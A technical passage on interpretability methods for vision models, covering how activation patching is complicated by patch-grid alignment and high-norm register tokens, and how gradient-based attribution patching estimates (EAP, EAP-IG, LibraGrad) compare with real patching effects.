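Patching mixes an activation from the source run into the target run, which is the run under intervention. The source activation's share of the mixture, ε, is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, where 1 is full replacement. Smaller values show whether the answer shifts gradually or only after most of the activation has changed, though a mixture of two natural activations may be unlike those the model normally produces.

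The edits should also be made in both directions. In V-SEAM and the ForAug pairs, the edited image is always the corrupted one, so traces of editing coincide with the absence of the original property. A component that responds to those traces could be mistaken for one that detects the object. Turning some corgis into cats and some cats into corgis makes it possible to tell these components apart, because the traces then appear equally often with each animal.

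## Patch position and the size of the patched unit

A matched image pair keeps most of the scene in place, but activation patching also needs a rule for which activation replaces which. The usual rule is to copy a token's activation to the same position in the other run. This works for the name swap but not for two photographs whose contents do not line up.

### Objects that straddle the grid

Objects also vary in size and cut across the borders between image patches. Suppose a square sign is 32 pixels wide and the network uses 16-pixel image patches. If the sign lines up with the grid, it fills exactly four patches. If it moves 8 pixels right and 8 pixels down, it touches nine, filling one and covering half of each of four others and a quarter of each of the remaining four. The sign looks the same to a person, but the contents of every token may have changed.

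Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, found a sparse autoencoder feature in the first layer of a vision transformer that detects L-shaped corners. It responds when a corner is well aligned with the patch grid but not when the same corner is split across several image patches. Activation patching between two photographs of a window that differ by a few pixels in framing could therefore show an effect of "corner" information, even though the window has the same corners in both.

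A researcher could instead match tokens by content, copying the ear in one photograph to the ear in the other, but tokens also carry information about their original position. Kim and colleagues found features that respond to particular rows, columns or single image patches in early layers, and to more diffuse areas in deeper ones. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that a linear model could still predict the exact position of 41.7% of ordinary tokens after the last block of a very large DINOv2 network. An ear token copied from the upper left to the lower right may therefore still encode its old position.

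### A network that counts shapes

Attention can make two tokens differ even if their pixels are identical, as with the square in the counting network. Huang and Chang, in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, traced this layer by layer in October 2025. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32, which has 12 blocks, to choose a count from 1 to 10. Their 1,000 images contain squares that fill one image patch and rectangles that fill three. Every image patch is either completely black or completely empty. The fine-tuned network gave the correct count for every training and test image.

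Huang and Chang ran six patching experiments on pairs of images, one with a rectangle beside the square and one without. They patched one layer at a time and measured the logit for "two" minus the logit for "one".

| Activation copied | Source image | Change in the answer | Layers where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Two objects | 1 to 2 | Early |
| Empty space in the rectangle's place | One object | 2 to 1 | Early |
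| Square | Two objects | 1 to 2 | Middle |
| Square | One object | 2 to 1 | Middle |
| CLS token | Two objects | 1 to 2 | Final |
| CLS token | One object | 2 to 1 | Final |

In the early layers, a token still represents what is in its own image patch, so copying the rectangle adds an object and copying empty space removes one. By the middle layers, copying the square has the same effect, because its token has picked up information about the rectangle.

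Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to predict the count from one object token, one background token or the CLS token. All the probes did poorly in the early layers. In the middle layers, where patching object tokens changed the answer, probes on those tokens were still inaccurate. Probes on the CLS token were already more than 90% accurate in the middle layers, but patching it had no effect until the final layers. Probes on object tokens also passed 90% accuracy in the final layers, where patching those tokens no longer had any effect.

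Huang and Chang offer a preliminary explanation. In the middle layers, attention reads from the object tokens and is still writing to the CLS token. A count copied into the CLS token at that stage has little influence because later layers keep adding information from the rest of the image. By the final layers, the CLS token already encodes the answer and takes in little from other positions. Regardless of this explanation, patching object tokens after the last block cannot change the output if the classifier reads only the CLS token.

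The probes may have done poorly in the middle layers partly because they had to choose among ten counts from a single token, while the patching experiment only needed the token to distinguish one object from two. A token that encodes "there are others" could change the answer from 1 to 2 and still be a poor predictor of whether the image has six shapes or seven. With a 75% training split, the probes would also have had only 750 training images, which is few for tokens with 768 entries.

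Pairs with more objects suggest that the middle-layer tokens carry only a rough count.

| Clean image | Corrupted image | Objects copied from the clean run | Highest count reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle and two squares | Rectangle | Rectangle and one square | 2 |
| Rectangle and two squares | Two squares | Both squares | 3 |
| Rectangle and three squares | Rectangle | Rectangle | 2 |
| Rectangle and three squares | Rectangle | Rectangle and one square | 3 |
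| Rectangle and three squares | Rectangle | Rectangle and two squares | Below 4 |

In the second row, both squares were already in the corrupted image, so the rise from 2 to 3 must come from information about the missing rectangle. The first row is weaker evidence, because copying a square adds a visible object, which would be enough to explain a count of 2. The effects were confined to a few layers. In the third row, the answer rose to 2 when the researchers patched the seventh, eighth or ninth block, but returned to 1 for the last three.

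Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs on only one trained network. They report that the patterns were general but give no average effects. The aligned black shapes make the experiment easy to interpret because they remove the difficulties of photographs, so the study cannot show at which layers a photograph classifier mixes its positions. It does show that mixing can make a patching map misleading even under ideal conditions. A map of the middle layers would mark the square as the place that determines whether the answer is 1 or 2, although the rectangle is what differs between the images.

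### Background tokens that store the whole image

Some tokens lose most of their connection to their own image patch. Darcet and colleagues found that 2.37% of the image-patch tokens in their DINOv2 network ended with a norm (the length of the vector) above 150, while most were below 100. These high-norm tokens appeared around block 15 of 40, mainly in patches that looked much like their neighbours, such as plain background. Linear models trained on single tokens showed that the high-norm tokens held less information about their own patches than other tokens did.

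| Prediction from one token | Ordinary | High-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Average error in position, in image patches | 0.79 | 5.09 |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |

Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network detects uninformative image patches and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. When they trained networks with registers to hold that information instead, the high-norm tokens disappeared.

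Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that fewer than ten MLP neurons determine where high-norm tokens appear in a CLIP-type network. These neurons were consistently very active at the positions of those tokens, in the layer where the high norms arose. When the researchers copied each neuron's highest activation to a position of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else, the high-norm token appeared at the chosen position. They could also move it to an extra token added without retraining the network.

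The researchers also moved high-norm tokens onto words written on photographs to mislead CLIP. The success rate of these attacks fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, almost the same as with the words covered in their average colour (7.6%). The network therefore seems to lose what a high-norm token's own image patch showed, rather than store it elsewhere.

High-norm tokens create two problems for activation patching. First, a high-norm token in an empty sky can make the map highlight the wrong place, just as the grass token that stores information about a dog can. Second, two photographs may have high-norm tokens in different places, so patching can copy an ordinary token over a high-norm one. This removes some of the network's storage, which can do damage regardless of what the sky looks like. When Jiang and colleagues switched off the neurons responsible for the high norms without moving those norms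 elsewhere, the network's ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 20%.

High-norm tokens can appear in different positions even when two images share a background. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) cropped each photograph twice, shifting the second crop by one image patch in each direction, so nearly all the image patches appear in both crops with identical pixels. They aligned the shared patches and measured how far attention from the CLS token had to move to turn one crop's map into the other's. In CLIP-B/16, attention on high-norm tokens had to move 5.4 image patches on average, compared with 2.5 for attention on ordinary tokens. Some of the gap may arise because there are so few high-norm tokens that moving one changes the map a lot. But attention on ordinary tokens also shifted, although the shared pixels were the same.

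Researchers should therefore plot the token norms in both runs before patching, and test high-norm positions separately from the rest. They cannot assume which networks are affected. Darcet and colleagues had seen high-norm tokens only in large versions of DINOv2. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the main findings on the giant DINOv2 network but also found high-norm tokens in several small networks, though not in the smallest DINOv2 tested. In another DINOv2 network, some tokens attracted unusually strong attention without having a high norm, so a plot of norms can miss them.

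The loss of position information also varied between networks. In the CLIP-type network that Baxevanakis and colleagues tested, a probe found the exact position slightly more often for high-norm tokens than for ordinary ones (8.2% against 6.8%), though its average error was larger for high-norm tokens. In PVT, a transformer that shrinks its grid from stage to stage, the probe located every high-norm token correctly.

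Using a network with registers avoids part of the problem. DINOv3 has them, and according to *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), its developers adopted them after comparing other remedies. Each register starts from its own learned vector, so "register 2" is the same slot in every image, like the CLS token. Patching a register can show that image-level information matters, but not where in the image that information came from.

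It is still unclear how much such stored information matters. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, trained sparse autoencoders on the eighth layer of the small DINOv2 networks, with and without registers. Removing the five most active features from the registers cut the similarity between the network's original and altered representations by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for high-norm tokens. They concluded that registers are far more important than high-norm tokens.

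But Baxevanakis and colleagues found no true high-norm tokens in the small DINOv2 without registers. Varma and colleagues simply took the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms, so a small effect is not surprising. Removing the five least active register features also caused a drop of 47.05%, which suggests the damage had little to do with what the features represent. The drop may come from replacing the registers with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of them. A run with the full reconstruction and no features removed would test this.

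### How much to patch at once

A researcher who cannot rely on single positions can patch a larger unit. Larger units differ in how closely the two images must line up and in how much patching them can reveal about location.

| Unit | What should line up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One token | The contents of one image patch | Misses evidence spread over many tokens |
| A token and its neighbours | The contents of a small region | Gives a coarser map |
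| All tokens of an object | The outlines of the two objects | Misses information copied to the background |
| All tokens in a layer | Nothing | Cannot locate anything in the image |
| One head's output at all positions | The layout of the scene | Transfers the other image's layout too |
| The average over positions | Nothing | Cannot distinguish left from right |

Patching a single token often has too little effect to change the model's answer. In the colour experiments of *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, patching only the last position of the sequence, which is common practice with language models, left 90% to 98% of the answers unchanged. Patching only the text tokens changed at most 2% of the answers. In the three larger models tested, patching all the image tokens had the same effect as patching the whole sequence.

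CAAP patches 3 by 3 squares of tokens, a compromise between patching one token and patching a whole object. This requires no object outlines, but a 14 by 14 grid has only 144 complete 3 by 3 squares, and neighbouring squares share six of their nine tokens. The resulting map cannot separate evidence from two adjacent image patches very well.

When an edit changes only one object, it seems natural to patch that whole object. Wang and colleagues restore only the tokens in the edited region. This becomes less reliable once attention has copied information out of the region, which happens early in a vision-language model because the image encoder mixes information across positions before the language model receives any image tokens.

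In one experiment, *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether exchanging the tokens of two coloured squares, one on the left and one on the right, reverses their order in the model's answer. Exchanging only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer at any layer, but exchanging each square together with the strip of background around it did. The paper concludes that background tokens also carry the order of the objects. The strips contain many more tokens than the squares, though, so a good control would be to exchange the background strips and leave the squares in place.

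Masks are harder to use when the objects differ in size. Suppose a dog covers 40 image patches in the clean photograph, a cat covers 30 in the corrupted one, and 25 positions are covered by both. Copying the dog's 40 tokens leaves five cat tokens behind, perhaps a tail. Copying all 45 positions covered by either animal removes the whole cat, but also copies five background tokens from the dog photograph. If the backgrounds match, copying all 45 is usually better, because leftover cat tokens are direct evidence for the wrong answer.

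Replacing one head's output at every position requires no masks and can show which heads matter. It works better on edited pairs, where the layout hardly changes, than on separate photographs.

Averages avoid the alignment problem completely. A researcher can compute the mean token of each image at some layer and add the difference to every position of the target run:

h_new(j) = h_target(j) + mean(h_source) − mean(h_target)

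Patching only the mean over tokens gives the target the source's average contents while keeping the differences between the target's own positions. If both images contain a red and a blue square and differ only in which is on the left, the two means may be almost equal, so patching would have little effect. Averaging also weakens small objects, because a change in two of 196 tokens moves the mean by about 1% of that change. Kim and colleagues also average feature activations over tokens, but they do so to keep their circuits small.

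It helps to patch several different units on the same pair of inputs. If patching the object's tokens restores the answer and patching the background's tokens does not, the information is probably still at the object's position. If only patching both together restores it, a map made by patching one token at a time will miss most of the effect. Patching an equal number of random tokens shows how much of the effect comes from the size of the unit alone.

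### Grid cells in a convolutional network

Convolutional networks mix positions more gradually. Each cell of a feature map can respond only to pixels within its receptive field, a square region of the image that grows from layer to layer. The stride is the distance in pixels between the centres of the receptive fields of neighbouring cells. If a layer has filters k cells wide and moves them s cells at a time, the receptive field r and the stride j change as follows:

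r_new = r + (k − 1) · j

j_new = j · s

The table applies these formulas to the common version of ResNet-50 that shrinks the grid with its 3 by 3 filters. The last two columns are for an object 40 pixels wide in the middle of a 224-pixel image.

| End of stage | Grid | Stride | Receptive field | Cells across the object | Cells across that it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 35 | 10 | About 18 |
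| 2 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 91 | 5 | About 16 |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 267 | 2 or 3 | All 14 |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 32 | 427 | 1 or 2 | All 7 |

If two images differ only in this object, their stage 1 activations differ only within a central region of about 18 by 18 cells, so patching cells outside that region has no effect. Copying only the 10 by 10 cells directly over the object leaves a border of cells that still respond to the other image, so the patched unit should include that border.

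By the end of stage 3, the grid has the same spacing as that of a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, but each central cell can respond to the whole image. Pixels near the centre of the receptive field usually have the most influence because they reach the cell by more paths. A late cell therefore still tends to reflect the part of the image at its location, but this is no longer guaranteed.

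Convolution also lets researchers correct for movement. A CNN applies the same filters everywhere, so if an object moves by a whole number of strides, its activations move by the same number of cells, except near the edges of the image. A 32-pixel shift moves them eight cells in stage 1 and one cell in stage 4, and the researcher can copy the activations to their new positions. A 6-pixel shift isn't a whole number of cells in any stage, which causes a similar problem to an object straddling image patches.

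### Swapping one property instead of a whole token

A token for a red square represents its colour, shape and position, and patching the token replaces all three. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) replaced only the part of the token that represents colour or shape. They fine-tuned vision transformers to decide whether two objects have the same colour and shape. Each object lay within one image patch in networks with 32-pixel image patches, and within exactly four in networks with smaller ones. They aligned the objects this way to use language-model methods, which usually assume meaningful units such as words.

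Their intervention changes a token h using a token h_source from another image:

h_new = h + Rᵀ M R (h_source − h)

The matrix R rotates the vector into new coordinates, M selects some of those coordinates, and Rᵀ rotates the result back. If M selects all of them, this is ordinary activation patching. Training finds an R and M for which swapping a property, such as colour, changes the network's answer as expected. For example, if the two objects differ only in colour, giving one the colour of the other should change the answer from "different" to "same".

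In a CLIP network with 16-pixel image patches, this worked for both colour and shape in the early layers, so the network represents the two properties separately there. From layer 5 onwards, it worked no more often than chance. The attention patterns fit this result. Object tokens attended mainly to their own object in the first six layers, attention between the two objects peaked at layer 6, and after that object tokens attended almost entirely to the background. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the computation had moved into background tokens that serve as registers.

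In a harder task, the network had to decide whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, such as "different". From about layer 5 onward, linear probes could read each pair's relation from its tokens. Adding the probe's direction for "different" to the tokens of a "same" pair reliably changed the final answer when done at layer 5, but not in deeper layers. Adding the direction for the pair's existing relation had little effect at any layer. As in the counting network, the object tokens still contained the information long after the network had stopped using it.

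*From Edges to Depth* (2026) swapped one direction that represents depth in a vision transformer and measured how quickly later layers overwrote the change. After a swap at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained one layer later and 18% at layer 12. After a swap at layer 1, only 12% remained at layer 2. An early swap with no effect on the output may therefore have been overwritten, so it does not show that the network does not use depth.

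Searching for a subspace gives less direct evidence than ordinary patching, because training selects R and M for changing the answer. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that such a method can be too flexible to reflect how the network normally works. They limited this risk by working on the residual stream and running a control experiment. They also put new values into the subspaces. In layers 2 and 3, the network failed on random vectors but could often compare colours or shapes made by adding two existing representations, so the comparison is more general than a list of memorised objects.

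DINOv2 gave similar results, while most of the other pretrained networks separated colour and shape less clearly. On photographs, finding such a subspace would require many pairs that differ in a known property, and the researcher would still have to decide which tokens belong to each object.

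## Gradient estimates of patching effects

Patching every attention head of a ViT-B/16 at every position takes 28,368 runs for one pair of images. Patching each of the 3,072 MLP neurons in every layer at every position would take about 7.3 million more. Attribution patching estimates all these effects with roughly the compute of four forward passes. The estimates can be badly wrong, though, and noisy gradients make them less reliable in vision transformers.

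### A tangent instead of a patch

Treat the effect metric m as a function of one activation a, with everything else in the run fixed. Copying the clean value into the corrupted run has the effect

m(a_clean) − m(a_corrupted)

Attribution patching replaces m with its tangent at the corrupted value, which is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion:

estimate = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇m(a_corrupted)

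The gradient ∇m measures how fast the metric changes with each entry of the activation. One backward pass computes it for every activation in the network, so each estimate then needs only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum. To estimate the effect of copying in the opposite direction, the researcher swaps the two values and takes the gradient in the clean run.

Suppose m(a) = tanh(a), which rises steeply near zero and then levels off, and a is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. The true effect is 0.995. The gradient at the corrupted value is 1, so the estimate is 3, about three times too large. The gradient at the clean value is only about 0.01, so the estimate is 0.03 (ignoring the sign), which makes the activation look irrelevant.

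Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching* as a way to find candidates for more rigorous tests. Nanda reports that the approximation is decent for small activations, such as one head's output, but bad for large ones, such as a whole residual-stream vector.

Because the estimates are linear, those for single positions add up to the estimate for all the positions together. This is convenient, but the sum can be far too small when positions are redundant. Suppose forty image patches show a cat, each contributes 0.075 to a total of 3, and the metric is the tanh of that total. Removing one patch's contribution lowers the metric by 0.0008, close to the clean-run estimate of 0.0007. Removing all forty contributions lowers the metric by 0.995, but the forty estimates add up to only 0.03.

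*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components in language models. One is saturated attention. If a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes to its query or key (the vectors that determine the attention weights) have almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even though a large change could redirect the head. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly with the new query or key, and use the gradient only for the computation that follows. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

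The other reason is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the metric by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate drops to 0.05. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates.

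### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients, an older method for attributing a prediction to pixels, does not rely on the gradient at one end. It moves in a straight line from a reference image x̄ to the photograph x and averages the gradient along the way. The credit for pixel i is

IG(i) = (x(i) − x̄(i)) · average of ∂f/∂x(i) along the line

where f is the model's output. If the average is exact, the credits of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(x̄). The same idea repairs the tanh example with only five gradients.

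| Gradient taken at | Average gradient | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.03 |
| 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1, 2.7 | 0.332 | 0.995 |
| 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4, 3.0 | 0.232 | 0.70 |

The third row divides the line into five steps and uses their midpoints, while the last row uses the end of each step. With so few steps, this choice makes a considerable difference.

Researchers who search for circuits need estimates for connections as well as components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) provides them. In a transformer, the input to a component v is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so corrupting the connection from u to v changes v's input by the difference between u's two outputs. The score is

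EAP(u → v) = (z_u,corrupted − z_u,clean) · ∇L

where z_u is the output of u, L is the negative of the metric, and the gradient is with respect to v's input in the clean run. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections, and EAP scores them all together.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) combines EAP with integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG. It runs the model on five blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, using the step ends from the last row of the table, and averages the gradients. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence from the clean run as a metric, which plain EAP cannot do because that divergence is at its minimum in the clean run, where its gradient is zero.

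On six language tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP. But for sentences like the one about John and Mary, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 0.6 of the logit difference, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG's scores were not consistently closer to the real patching effects than EAP's. Hanna and colleagues attribute EAP-IG's advantage to better scores for the few connections that matter most. Żukowska and colleagues later compared both methods with sequential patching in vision transformers.

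Newer variants do not always help. EAP-GP changes the integration path to avoid flat regions, but *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found it did worse than EAP-IG on two language tasks.

The step from pixels to tokens is linear, so blending two photographs' tokens is the same as blending their pixels. An equal blend of a corgi and a cat is a double exposure, and the network's response to it affects every score. With a matched image pair, the double exposure is limited to the edited region. *Beyond Patching* notes that EAP and EAP-IG both need an aligned corrupted input, so using gradients does not remove the difficulty of finding one.

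### Reference images and reference activations

The first factor in integrated gradients is the difference between a pixel and its reference value. With a black reference image, this factor is zero for every black pixel, so a penguin's black feathers get zero attribution, however much the classifier depends on them.

In a 2020 article in the journal *Distill*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee compared other references, including blurred images, random noise and averages over many references. If a model adds up the brightness of an image's pixels, each with weight 1, the credit for a pixel is its brightness minus the reference value, so changing the reference changes the credit.

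| Pixel | Black reference | White reference | Average over uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| White (1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A single noise image does not systematically exclude any colour, but its speckles appear in the map. Averaging over many noise images removes the speckles, and in this linear model it has the same effect as using a grey reference. Averaging over real photographs instead gives zero credit to pixels that match the dataset's average pixel. A blurred reference gives credit to edges and textures but very little to the middle of a large plain surface, which blurring hardly changes. In a nonlinear network, averaging the credits over many references differs from using their average image, so a pixel of average brightness can still get some credit.

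Attribution patching also multiplies the gradient by a difference, so activations have the same problem. In the earlier boat example, it therefore estimates zero effect for the water detector, which agrees with real patching.

Kim and colleagues use each sparse autoencoder feature's median activation over the dataset as its reference value. If a feature is inactive on most images, its median is probably at or near zero, so it gets credit only when it is active. The absence of stripes may help a network choose "horse" over "zebra", but a stripe feature that is inactive in both the photograph and the reference gets no credit for this.

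### Why gradients in vision transformers are noisy

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, attribute much of the trouble to multiplication and division inside the transformer. A classical CNN combines weighted sums with piecewise-linear activation functions, so near any given image its output is a weighted sum of the pixels plus constant terms. Multiplying each pixel and each constant by its gradient and adding the products gives exactly the network's output, a property Mehri and colleagues call completeness.

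Gradient times input does not equal the output for products and quotients such as x · x and x / x. If x = 3, then x · x = 9, but the gradient is 6, so gradient times input is 18, twice the output. For x / x, the output is 1 but the gradient is 0, so the input gets no credit.

The normalisation layers in a transformer contain a division of this kind. Without its learned rescaling, LayerNorm turns (1, 3) into (−1, 1), because the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. It also turns (2, 6) into (−1, 1). Because multiplying the vector by a positive constant doesn't change the output, gradient times input sums to zero for each output entry, even though the outputs are −1 and 1.

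LibraGrad leaves the forward pass alone, so the predictions do not change, and corrects only the backward pass.

| Operation | Change in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm | Treat the standard deviation as a constant |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| GELU and SiLU activation functions | Treat the factor that multiplies the input as a constant |
| Product of two parallel branches | Halve the gradient through each branch |

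With the standard deviation fixed at 1 in the example, gradient times input gives −1 and 1, which match the outputs.

Mehri and colleagues tested the correction with pixel attribution maps on seven transformer families, using a small version of EVA2 and large or huge versions of the others. Their main method, FullGrad+, adds up gradient-based credits from all layers. The correction raised its average score on a deletion test from 40.6 to 64.2, where higher is better and random maps score 25.4. Agreement with object outlines also rose, from 43.4 to 67.9, so the gain does not depend only on how the deletion test hides pixels. Their tables contain exceptions to the improvement, which they describe as universal. For example, GradCAM+'s agreement with object outlines on the huge DeiT3 fell from 60.3 to 46.7.

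The LayerNorm part of the correction mattered most. On the small EVA2 transformer, the full correction scored 71.7 on deletion, compared with 48.0 for ordinary gradients. Omitting the LayerNorm part reduced the score to 49.9, while omitting the attention part reduced it to 65.2. Omitting both gave 61.2, so correcting attention without LayerNorm was worse than correcting neither.

Integrated gradients did not solve the problem. With 50 steps from a zero reference, the sum of its credits differed from the correct total by 6.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for plain gradient times input. LayerNorm may explain this error. Shrinking a vector towards zero leaves its normalised version unchanged until the vector is almost exactly zero, so nearly all the change occurs in a tiny part of the path, which 50 evenly spaced steps can miss.

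When used to estimate patching effects, the correction misses any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends, because it treats attention weights as constants. In the language-model circuit for John and Mary, some heads work this way, steering the copying heads away from the repeated name. Kramár and colleagues instead recompute the attention weights exactly, so their estimate includes such effects. LibraGrad's results show that ignoring these effects often gives better attribution maps, but the corrected gradient is no longer the gradient of the real network.

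Relevance propagation also changes the backward pass. It starts with the value of the output and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs of each operation according to how much they contributed. Ideally, the total stays the same at every layer. Transformers need special rules for attention and normalisation, such as those in AttnLRP. AttnLRP averaged 44.9 on the deletion test, and the total credit it assigned differed from the model's output by an average of 13.6. LibraGrad's complete version had an error of zero, as the theory predicts. These comparisons come from the paper that introduced LibraGrad. For language models, RelP replaces the ordinary gradient in attribution patching with relevance propagation.

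### Corrected gradients and circuit faithfulness

Kim and colleagues applied LibraGrad to the estimates behind their residual replacement model, which describes a vision transformer as a network of sparse autoencoder features. They had to extend the correction to treat each token's standard deviation as a constant too, because their autoencoders also divide the token by it and multiply by it again afterwards.

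The table compares circuits found with and without the correction on 1,500 random ImageNet images. The metric is the target logit minus the mean logit. The table gives the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, measured at several sizes, as a percentage.

| Unit and network | Random circuit | Ordinary gradient | Corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features, supervised ViT | 30.2 | 74.2 | 94.1 |
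| Features, DINOv2 | 27.5 | 64.1 | 85.1 |
| Features, CLIP | 27.0 | 52.2 | 82.3 |
| Neurons, supervised ViT | 24.9 | 26.3 | 61.4 |
| Neurons, DINOv2 | 24.7 | 26.7 | 42.8 |
| Neurons, CLIP | 25.0 | 30.2 | 32.4 |

For features, the correction added 19.9 to 30.1 points. This is good evidence that the correction improves the ranking of features, because the faithfulness test intervenes on the network instead of relying on gradients. The gains for neurons were uneven, and CLIP's neuron circuits improved by only 2.2 points. With ordinary gradients, the neuron circuits in the supervised network and DINOv2 were hardly better than random ones.

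The scores average over many circuit sizes, so 94.1 does not mean that one small circuit preserves 94.1% of the metric. The experiment also does not show how close each estimate is to the effect of a real intervention, because a ranking can be good even if every estimate is twice as large as it should be. Comparing the estimates with the measured effects of ablating a few hundred features would show this.

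Kim and colleagues also measured whether ablating the selected features in one layer reduced the activations of the selected features in later layers. The correction raised this score from 48.6 to 54.5 for the supervised network, from 43.4 to 54.8 for DINOv2 and from 43.0 to 53.8 for CLIP. These smaller gains suggest that the correction helped more with selecting features than with describing how they influence one another.

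### Hundreds of tokens in one backward pass

Estimating connections between features is expensive for images because each feature has an activation at every token. For an upstream feature u and a downstream feature d, Kim and colleagues add up the influence of every upstream token i on every downstream token j:

I(u → d) = Σ_i Σ_j (∂m/∂d(j)) · (∂d(j)/∂u(i)) · (u(i) − u′(i))

where u′ is the reference value. With 197 tokens, the sum has 38,809 terms. The obvious procedure runs a separate backward pass for each downstream feature at each token, or 197 passes per feature.

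They avoid this with what they call the Jacobian-vector product trick. For each downstream feature, the researcher

1. computes the weights g(j) = ∂m/∂d(j), which measure how strongly the metric depends on the feature at each token;
2. treats these weights as constants and forms the single number Σ_j g(j) · d(j);
3. runs one backward pass from that number to all the upstream tokens.

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the result is the same as with 197 separate passes. Kim and colleagues report a speed-up of about 200 times, to a few seconds per image on one GPU.

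The result no longer shows which token influenced which, and contributions of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose the weights at two downstream tokens are 0.5 and 2, and a unit increase in an upstream activation changes the feature by 4 at the first token and −1 at the second. The contributions are 2 and −2, so the connection scores zero although it matters at both tokens. Kim and colleagues accept this loss of detail because neighbouring tokens often carry similar information and a smaller circuit is easier to read. They acknowledge that some interactions between tokens, such as those involving the CLS token, could be important.

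### When to run the real patch

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how far the estimates can be from real patching effects in language models. For the five components with the largest real effects, they divided the average error by the range of real effects. The result was between 7% and 69% across 14 model-task combinations. One head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest real effect but the 27th-largest estimate, which was too small by a factor of 4.4.

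They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, rather than from the shape of the patched component's own activation function. To detect it, they measure how much the gradient itself changes in the direction of the patch:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |estimate|)

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. Computing R takes one extra backward pass per component and does not require computing all of H. On the language model Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong.

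Adding the second-order term ½δᵀHδ to the estimate often corrects much of the error. On the name task in Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the error from 19.8% to 8.4%, and dividing the patch into five smaller steps reduced it to 3.5%. But on the same task in Pythia-410M, the one-step correction increased the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, because the patch was too large for a second-order approximation.

The tanh example shows that the score R can miss a large error. At a = 0, the second derivative is zero, so R is also zero, although the estimate is three times too large. At a = 3, R is about 3, which clearly indicates a problem. Calculating the estimate from both ends would also reveal the error, since 3 and 0.03 disagree. But if a runs from −3 to 3, both ends give an estimate of 0.06, while the true effect is 1.99. R is about 6 at either end in that case, so each check can catch an error that the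 other misses.

A researcher who names a component as part of an explanation still needs to patch it for real, even after running both checks. Kramár and colleagues patch components in order of estimated effect, starting with the largest, which removes false positives. For an image pair with 28,368 candidates, checking the top 100 takes 100 patched runs. Real patching matters even more with LibraGrad, because its corrected gradient deliberately leaves out some of the network's responses.

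Researchers also need to check a low estimate before concluding that a component is unimportant. Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and use the results to bound how large a missed effect could plausibly be. With images, it would make sense to also patch groups of neighbouring tokens, since random subsets may leave enough of an object intact to preserve the prediction.

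Real patching is especially important when the change is large, as with a blank image or a whole residual-stream vector. It is also important when the metric is a probability close to 0 or 1. At a probability of 0.998, the gradient with respect to the target's logit is only 0.002, so nearly every component looks unimportant. A logit difference avoids this saturation, but not saturation inside the network.

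## Circuits made of neurons and channels

Gradient estimates and actual activation patching both score components one at a time, so a circuit search must also use those scores to select a set of components. In most automated searches over neurons or channels, the researcher chooses a target, such as a class or one late channel, scores earlier units by their influence on it, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The researcher then tests the selection by removing either the selected units or everything else.

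This plan suits convolutional networks because their wiring is easy to follow. In a plain CNN, channel d computes its feature map A(d) from the maps A(s) of the previous layer:

A(d) = Σ K(d, s) * A(s) + b(d), summed over all channels s in the previous layer

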